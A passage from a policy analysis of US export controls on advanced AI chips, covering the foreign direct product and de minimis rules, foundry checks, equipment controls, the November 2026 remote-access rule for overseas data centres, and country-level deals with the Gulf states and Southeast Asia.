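2. **Performance.** The chip must also meet the thresholds of 3A090, or be part of a computer that does. An ordinary chip from the same production line does not fall under this version of the rule.
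3. **Destination and parties.** A chip that passes both tests is subject to the EAR. Whether it needs a licence depends on where it is going and on who will receive it.
4. **Review.** If it does need one, BIS applies its policy for that destination, which for a direct shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai is a presumption of denial.

BIS first applied this test to advanced chips in October 2022, for shipments to China, and a year later extended it to many other countries. At first it promised to approve most licences for destinations outside the arms-embargo group. The AI Diffusion Rule then extended the test to shipments worldwide. When BIS formally withdrew most of that rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide test, as Morrison Foerster point out. A Taiwanese chip on its way to Germany can therefore be subject to US law without needing a licence. The United States keeps its authority over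 the chip in case the German buyer later wants to send it to China.

Another version of the foreign direct product rule depends on who the customer is. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips to the Entity List with a "footnote 4" designation. Foundries making chips for these companies need a licence before delivery, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A foundry that recognises a listed customer doesn't have to work out the TPP of its design, but the customer can try to order through an unlisted company.

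The de minimis rule is a separate ground for controlling foreign products, based on the American parts inside them. A foreign product usually becomes subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for Iran and a few other heavily sanctioned destinations. A $400,000 foreign machine with $120,000 of controlled American parts has 30 percent US content, which is over the usual limit. With $80,000 of such parts, it would be under the limit. A manufacturer whose product contains few American parts may be able to replace enough of them to get below the limit. BIS can prevent this by setting the limit at zero for a particular item or use, as it did in November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese customers.

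### Where the buyer's parent is based

A company can easily get around a destination test by using a foreign subsidiary. Under the original rule, a Chinese company could buy controlled chips for an office in many third countries without a licence. The headquarters test, in force since November 2023, covers the buyer's ultimate parent as well as the buyer, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

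The headquarters test can still fail if a buyer's legal ownership misrepresents who is behind it. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the rise of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company later added to the Entity List. In November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the test, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly incorporated Singapore company. Four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

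Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, then committed to become Megaspeed's main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Suppliers shipped them without licences because on paper the buyer was based in Singapore. Megaspeed denies evading US controls. McGuire thinks the company's history should at least have prompted questions about who was really behind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires closer checks, including on indirect ownership and control by people in China or the other arms-embargoed countries.

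The headquarters test also leaves out Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. Aivres, the Californian company that sold the racks to Indosat, is the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. McGuire reports that companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence, because US export controls do not prohibit such sales to Chinese firms on American soil. The controls apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

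Aivres still needs a licence when it ships chips to a destination or buyer that requires one, and a seller also breaks the law if it knows the buyer plans an illegal export. But BIS receives no licence application for the first sale. By the time the chips leave the country, they belong to a company whose parent could not have bought them directly. McGuire says Aivres may have kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025.

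### What a foundry can check

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips can design its own and pay a foreign foundry to make them. The foreign direct product rule covers those chips too, if they meet the thresholds of 3A090, but the foundry may not know whether they do. It receives files that describe the circuits, and its contract may forbid it to analyse them. Even with permission, it may struggle to calculate a design's performance. Another company may later package the dies, mounting one or more of them, often with memory, in a finished chip. A die under the threshold on its own can end up in a package that exceeds it.

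In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a design as suspicious if it combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors. The agency later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds. A year after the guidance, analysts found a TSMC-made die in an AI processor from Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. TSMC had made dies of that kind for another Chinese designer, Sophgo.

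Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security has presumed that any logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer (the figures are labels for generations of production) is a 3A090.a chip unless someone shows otherwise. A foundry knows which process it is using and can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip, but it can't confirm TPP nearly as easily.

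The original rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that qualifies for a temporary authorisation. The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek.
- The foundry itself packages the chip outside China and confirms that the finished product is below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

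The transistor limit roughly separated phone chips from data-centre chips. A leading phone processor has about 20 billion transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. BIS kept Chinese designers off the approved list because it thought they would face pressure to give foundries false information, but their chips could still qualify by transistor count.

In November 2026 BIS closed both transistor-count routes to designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or with parent companies there. It also closed them to designers linked to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, by the Korean journalist 이 (2026), explains the concern that a Chinese-funded shell company in Southeast Asia could divide an AI processor into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

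TSMC responded within days by suspending affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtained US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It will generally limit these customers to its much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Some Chinese AI chip designers used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect. TSMC could previously check the computing power of certain Chinese designs and make those that fell outside the controls, but it is no longer allowed to rely on such checks.

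Samsung also stopped some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the Financial Times, lists ByteDance and Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu, among Samsung's Chinese customers. It also reports that under the wider rule, Chinese phone companies can no longer avoid a licence by showing that a processor isn't for AI. An industry source expected Washington to approve ordinary phone chips but thought the wait could seriously disrupt production.

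BIS accepted that drawback to use a measure that a foundry can verify. The production process identifies the chips that worry officials less precisely than TPP does, but it is far harder to lie about. A foreign factory often has to rely on its customer to report a chip's TPP.

### Memory and chipmaking machines

Denying China finished chips gives it a reason to build its own supply, so the United States also restricts what Chinese factories need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. The new entry, 3A090.c, covers memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. A Chinese designer that gets its processor dies from a domestic foundry still needs this memory.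 The control applied to separate stacks but not to memory already mounted beside a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which has six stacks, until April 2025.

Controls on chipmaking machines began in October 2022. They covered American equipment for advanced factories in China and barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced production there without a licence. BIS gave little notice and later argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

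American companies dominate several stages of chipmaking, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon make the most advanced lithography machines that China can still buy. China has been unable to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019, when the Dutch government withheld a licence. It continued to buy deep ultraviolet immersion machines, an older type that prints through a film of water. A factory can use these to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing each layer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

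The United States first sought agreement from Japan and the Netherlands. After talks in January 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for its newer immersion machines in September. The Dutch rules did not cover some older ASML models. In October the United States set the de minimis limit for those models at zero when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, so a single controlled American part brought a machine under US law unless the exporting country had its own control. The Netherlands took over licensing of those models in September 2024.

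The United States used the same mixture of pressure and deference in December 2024, when it wrote a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment but let the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with comparable controls apply their own law to their exports instead. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, an exception also permits limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions, so that American suppliers can keep selling equipment for older chips.

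The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match US controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. Servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories would need a licence, which could matter as much as a ban on new sales because the machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance. McGuire says the bill would ban exports of all ASML's immersion machines to China. Stan reported on 9 December that the draft defence bills of 8 December 2026 contain identical versions of the act and that Congress could vote on the package within days.

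The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond US borders unacceptable between partners, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington to lobby against the bill. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of net revenue at the Dutch toolmaker ASML, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The bill could also affect the Japanese toolmakers Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

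The United States probably has the means to enforce such a demand for now. ASML makes the light sources for its immersion machines in San Diego, and replacing them would take years. But a threat to use that dependence gives ASML and its Japanese competitors a reason to buy fewer American parts. After the October 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products would replace American ones, and BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone. If the allies adopt the controls themselves, their customs officers can enforce them and their companies gain nothing by removing American parts.

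The bill makes some allowance for allied interests. It exempts factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, including large Samsung and SK Hynix memory plants, and its rules would expire after five years.

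## Controlling computing power rented in third countries

A Chinese developer that can't import a Blackwell chip may still be able to rent one abroad. Its engineers in Shanghai can send data and instructions over a network to a machine in Jakarta or Johor and get the results back. For years this usually needed no US licence, because export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and the rented chip stays in the same place.

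In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley, adds that the agency treated hosted software similarly. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server, provided they could not download it or otherwise receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

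In 2009, cloud customers mostly rented ordinary servers that they could also have bought. After the chip controls of October 2022, the 2009 opinion let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could lawfully ship to it. This remained true after the headquarters test was introduced in November 2023. ByteDance then needed a licence to own controlled chips in Singapore, but it could still rent them from another company there.

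Ordinary commercial rentals of computing power stayed outside US export controls until November 2026. In May 2025, however, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train models for a Chinese party's military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

### How much Chinese developers rented

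Most available figures describe single deals, such as ByteDance's plan for about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia and INF Tech's 2,304 in Jakarta. Alibaba committed to become the main customer of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. A Wall Street Journal investigation, cited in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026), found that giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

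After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The US government was still working out the scale of these rentals that summer.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the price Indosat paid for its racks, that sum would buy about 290,000 Blackwell chips. The true number must be lower, because cloud contracts also cover buildings and electricity, and some of the business may not have involved Chinese customers.

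AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report of 12 November, describes Chinese companies contacting overseas data-centre operators to reserve capacity. A major Chinese cloud provider discussed doing the same, and smaller laboratories considered approaching the big providers in Southeast Asia. They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help a bill restricting remote access pass Congress.

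Nvidia had already begun to set its own limits. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business.

The government released the rule four days after the Reuters report and put it into force on 19 November, with public comments to follow. Companies that had only reserved capacity gained little by doing so, because the rule's grace period is for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers.

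### How the data-centre control works

The new section 744.24 of the EAR controls the chips according to what they will be used for. This is less direct than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule. Wiley concludes that the section narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data centre itself can be in any country. The control covers 3A090 chips and the computers that contain them, but not separately shipped high-bandwidth memory.

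Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to look at the facts, so a supplier can't protect itself by asking no questions. In the Jakarta deal, knowledge would have been easy to show because Aivres found INF Tech as a customer before selling the racks. It is harder to show when a supplier equips a data centre that has no tenants yet.

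The EAR count a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and two years later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security would require a licence from whoever makes the transfer, whether that is the owner, the operator or someone else. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale, so an operator that bought its racks second-hand would also need a licence.

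The control also has no de minimis exemption, so a covered American chip remains subject to it after a Taiwanese company builds it into a server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the exemption requires someone to check that the chips are still being used for recommendations.

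Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they risk "future export restrictions". That wording is probably a response to a weakness in the legal method, since a service that continues on chips delivered years ago may not involve a new transfer. The threat gives operators that want more American chips a strong reason to apply, but it matters less to those that already have all the chips they need.

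BIS will review applications case by case, which is more favourable than its policy for purchases. A Chinese company that wants to buy Blackwell chips for its own building in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian company that wants to rent the same chips to the Chinese company does not.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Four of the 32 racks in Jakarta would together fall below it, and five would exceed it. INF Tech's whole cluster is about seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is more than a hundred times as large as the threshold.

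Since TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, dividing it by 16 gives the speed of the cluster on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer gets only part of the theoretical speed. At 40 percent utilisation the cluster delivers 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. In 90 days it completes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and it takes just over a year to reach 10²⁵.

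The table compares this with some known training totals. The developers published the figures for GPT-3 and Llama, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3 can be calculated from its published size and training data.

| Training run or benchmark | Operations | Time for a cluster at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Level at which EU law presumes systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
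| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| One-trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 years |

The threshold therefore stops a Chinese developer from using a single overseas data centre to train a very large model in a useful time, unless the operator gets a licence. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1, about 21 times the threshold. But a developer that stays below the threshold could train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open-weight models when it was released at the end of 2024. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly halve the times in the table.

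Better algorithms will make the same cluster more useful. The lowest estimate Barnett cites is that the computation needed for a given model falls threefold each year. Even at that rate, by late 2028 a cluster at the threshold could do in one year what takes 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations with 2026 methods, which is nearly enough to train the one-trillion-parameter model in the table. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to hold developers at the same level of ability.

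The threshold restricts running finished models much less. If each copy takes sixteen Blackwell chips, 330 chips could hold twenty copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, which is enough for a sizeable business but not for a free chatbot with tens of millions of users. Data centres with only H20s seem to fall outside the control, because the H20 is below the 3A090 thresholds.

A developer could also rent from several operators. The threshold applies to one data centre or to a set of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings in Johor that each provide Chinese companies with 8 million TPP stay below the threshold if they work separately, but exceed it if the operator runs them as one system. A developer could place separate jobs with unconnected operators. If the developer joined those sites over a network for one large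 training run, they might count as linked, but each operator might see only its own part of the run.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a buyer outside the arms-embargo group receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for small orders, according to *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, a summary of the rule on the website Policyrisk. The new threshold is less than half that. BIS could hardly set it much lower without covering ordinary companies that rent a few racks.

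Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap in the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. But US authorities can at least inspect it and give its operator orders, which they can't do in Johor.

### What an operator has to find out

A data-centre operator now has to know much more about its customers. The questions below follow from the rule's terms.

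| What the operator must establish | How it can get the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | A newly formed holding company hides the real parent |
| Whether anyone in China or another D:5 country owns or controls the customer indirectly | Control rests on loans or contracts that no share register shows |
| Whether the customer passes the capacity on | A reseller conceals its own customers |
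| How much computing power Chinese customers have in total | One developer uses several companies, or links sites that belong to different operators |
| What the customer does with the chips | A customer that claims the recommender exemption trains a language model |

Ownership is often the hardest thing to judge. AsiaOne reports that Singapore business filings show an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, financing a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. A loan does not make the borrower Chinese, but a lender that is also the main customer may have more influence than the shareholders. An operator would need the contracts as well as the company register to find out.

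Resale is another weak point because the rule covers indirect access. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 2,000 H100s to a Singapore company, which rents half of them to a developer in Hangzhou. The Malaysian operator is over the threshold, although its only direct customer is Singaporean. It can forbid resale in the contract and demand a list of users, but it has few ways to check the list. Operators that rent out whole machines usually can't see which programs their customers run.

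Nvidia plans to require cloud companies outside the United States to verify where their chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They may reveal that somebody has taken a server from Johor to Shenzhen, but they can't show who is logging in to a server that has stayed in Johor.

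The safest course for a supplier is to avoid Chinese customers entirely, and some now do. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips will not supply neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) if any of the capacity will go to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit had been half of the capacity. A Chinese start-up that wants 50 chips may find that nobody will rent to it, even though it is far below the legal threshold.

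Operators have started looking for other tenants. Since the rule took effect, thousands of B300s, a later Blackwell chip, have gone on sale, including many that operators had meant for Chinese customers. Asian data centres are seeking American buyers, and according to Stan, B300 rental prices fell about 7 percent in a month. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have paused loans for related projects and that the server makers Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship existing orders. The separate licence requirement for chips going to five countries partly explains this.

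### The dispute over earlier deals

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains significant assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals in which companies from China and the other listed countries had remote access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It points out that exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for entities" with headquarters in China. Read broadly, those words could cover chips sent to an Indonesian company if the supplier knows that a Chinese customer will use them. The supplier of the Jakarta racks might then have needed a licence even before the November rule.

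The agency's earlier opinions support the opposite view. Wiley states that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving such customers remote access. Nvidia said that the rules allowed these clouds by design, and Parekh likewise describes the arrangement as one that the US government chose. Even supporters of the new rule tend to speak of a gap in the law, which normally implies that the conduct was legal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

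The rule's unusual origin may help explain the break with past opinions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

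If the government acts on its broad reading, suppliers could face penalties for deals they made after taking legal advice. The 2009 and 2014 opinions would give them a good defence, because a court may be reluctant to punish a company for relying on an agency's published view. The uncertainty can still influence lenders and suppliers well before any court rules.

### Regulating access directly, or identifying customers

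Congress could remove much of the legal doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate cloud access to restricted technology. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. AsiaOne reported in mid-November that it was waiting for the Senate, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming legislation on 4 December.

Section 744.24 depends on a shipment or a transfer, so it is weakest where chips are already in place and their use does not change. A law that covered access itself could reach those chips, and perhaps Chinese companies' use of data centres in the United States. It would not make resellers or hidden owners easier to find. Its effect would depend largely on the regulations the department then wrote.

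In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Patel and colleagues support some restrictions on China but warn that poorly designed ones would damage American interests. They think politicians have not considered the consequences of this kind of legislation.

The controls will probably push business elsewhere. A Chinese developer that can't rent Nvidia chips may spend the money on Chinese ones, which helps their makers improve. The $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled business suggests that adjusting to the controls is expensive, at least for now, though their supporters can reply that operators are finding other tenants and that rental prices have fallen only 7 percent.

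Restricting rentals also sacrifices the information that cloud companies hold about their customers, since a developer that turns to smuggled chips is much harder to watch. AsiaOne found some evidence of that shift even before the rule, as traders in China's grey market began to stockpile restricted chips because they feared a crackdown. A counterargument is that US officials saw little of what happened in Malaysian data centres anyway, since the operators had no general duty to report to them.

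In January 2024, BIS proposed such a duty for American cloud companies. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. An executive order of October 2023 had set a provisional cutoff for such models at 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the new 12-million threshold would take more than ten years to perform that many.

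Cloud companies objected to the cost of the 2024 proposal and to collecting customers' personal data. They also feared losing customers to foreign competitors that would not have to comply. That fear had some basis, because the proposal would not have bound a wholly foreign company such as Indosat. Section 744.24 does apply to such companies, because they use American chips. The proposal had not become a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

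A government that wants to deny China computing power needs a licence requirement, but identification and reporting can provide much of what it needs if its main aim is to know who is training what. BIS could combine the two by granting licences to overseas data centres that identify their Chinese customers and report large training runs. Case-by-case review allows this, and also lets the administration tighten or relax the control without changing the rule. That flexibility would suit a middle path between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, which Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes as more likely than either.

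## Making a host country's chip supply conditional

Washington has no power to inspect or close a data centre in Johor, but it can bargain with the Malaysian government, which has that power and wants chips and the investment that comes with them. AsiaOne reports nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment in Malaysia since 2021. In such a bargain, the supplying state sets terms for the whole host country. It may ask the host to secure its data centres, screen their customers or side with it on foreign policy.

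### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set such terms worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and Britain | Largely free of licences, with no national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial |
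| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of denial for any quantity |

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. If a country put them all in one cluster and got 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, slightly more than is needed to train the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The cap would therefore have kept a middle-tier country far behind the United States in total computing power without stopping it from training a very large model.

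A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Data-centre operators could go much further by becoming approved ("validated") end users:

- **Universal status** was for companies from the top tier. One approval let them build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargo group, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
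- **National status** was for companies based anywhere outside the arms-embargo group. It covered specified locations and allowed each company the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

To be approved, operators had to meet the US government's own standard for highly secure cloud services, control physical access, vet staff and limit their reliance on suppliers from arms-embargoed countries. A single approved company could then receive more than six times the default chip cap for its whole country.

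The rule also covered the parameters of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but exempted open-weight models. A company that stored a covered model abroad would have had to protect it from theft.

Chip companies objected that the rule would cost them sales without making anyone safer, and Nvidia called it misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that middle-tier countries would turn to China for AI infrastructure. Allied governments disliked their ranking. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle, although the EU is a single market. The European Commission argued that the whole bloc should be able to buy American chips without limits.

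These objections were stronger as diplomatic complaints than as complaints about the number of chips allowed. Few middle-tier countries were close to the cap of 50,000 H100s, and a company with larger plans could apply for approval. But a Polish minister had to explain why Washington trusted Germany and not Poland, and a buyer planning a data centre for 2028 did not know what the next cap would be.

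On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster note that the department promised a replacement but had not fully settled its outline, and that companies were then unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. The formal withdrawal in November 2026 removed several of the rule's licence exceptions and its control on model parameters, but kept an exception for shipping chips abroad for manufacturing.

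### Separate deals with the Gulf states

The Trump administration replaced the common schedule with separate deals. During President Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, prevent diversion of the chips, and build or finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the Emirates. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced sales of several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a new state-owned AI company, starting with 18,000.

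Licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (a later Blackwell product), subject to security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip had only the B200's TPP, one company's allowance would total 1.26 billion TPP, about 1.6 times the default cap the AI Diffusion Rule had set for a whole country.

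The number of chips in place by then was far below the headline figures. Microsoft said that month that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates and held licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400.

In July 2026 the United States loosened its export controls on the Emirates much further. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced chips. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Ata (2026) notes in *Major US boost for UAE* that the Emirates were the first Arab state to join Country Group A:5, a list of close partners for export purposes. The July rule did not change the controls on Saudi Arabia.

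The Commerce Department justified the change by pointing to decades of Emirati help against Iran and its allies, including during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. According to Freifeld, it also cited trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) reports that the UAE's flagship AI company also plans to become an American company.

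In the same rule, the Trump administration promised to "favorably review" applications for MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks. Whatever the reason for the promise, suspicions of favoritism are hard to dispel when countries negotiate separate deals, whereas a published cap at least treats countries in the same tier alike.

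### Licences for five countries, and threats against the lax

Four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead tightened controls on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any of them. BIS attributes this to a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

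A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company next door must apply for one even if all its customers are Malaysian. The US government has reason to prefer Microsoft because it can give orders to an American company much more easily than to a Malaysian one. The host country still gets the building and the construction jobs, but its own companies compete at a disadvantage.

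The rule also contains a threat against governments. Commerce will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for chips going there
- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies or people involved in the evasion.

Import restrictions could be the most painful, because they could hit exporters that have nothing to do with AI. They also give Washington leverage over countries that could do without American chips. But the Commerce Department decides how lax a government must be to count as tolerant, and a government that can't tell what would satisfy Washington may take only visible steps, such as raids and public warnings.

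### How the five governments responded

None of the five openly defied the rule in its first weeks. Singapore's reputation was most at risk because Megaspeed has its headquarters there. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that the government described the country as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transit point for American chips bound for China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and consulting industry. According to Ang, Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there earlier in the year for an inquiry that the FBI requested.

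Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the rule while it investigated alleged re-exports. The trade minister said the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States. He would not accept a condition that prevented Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets. Anwar had told Trump this at a summit in Manila.

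The condition Anwar described concerns chips leaving Malaysian factories, whereas the November licence requirement concerns chips entering the country. He seems to have been talking about wider trade negotiations. Still, his position shows how little a host may give up when it agrees to American terms. Washington can already give orders to American companies in Malaysia, but it needs Malaysian help with the other companies, which are the ones Anwar wants to protect. Malaysia has been more cooperative than that speech suggests, since it has checked customs records and warned operators about the Megaspeed group.

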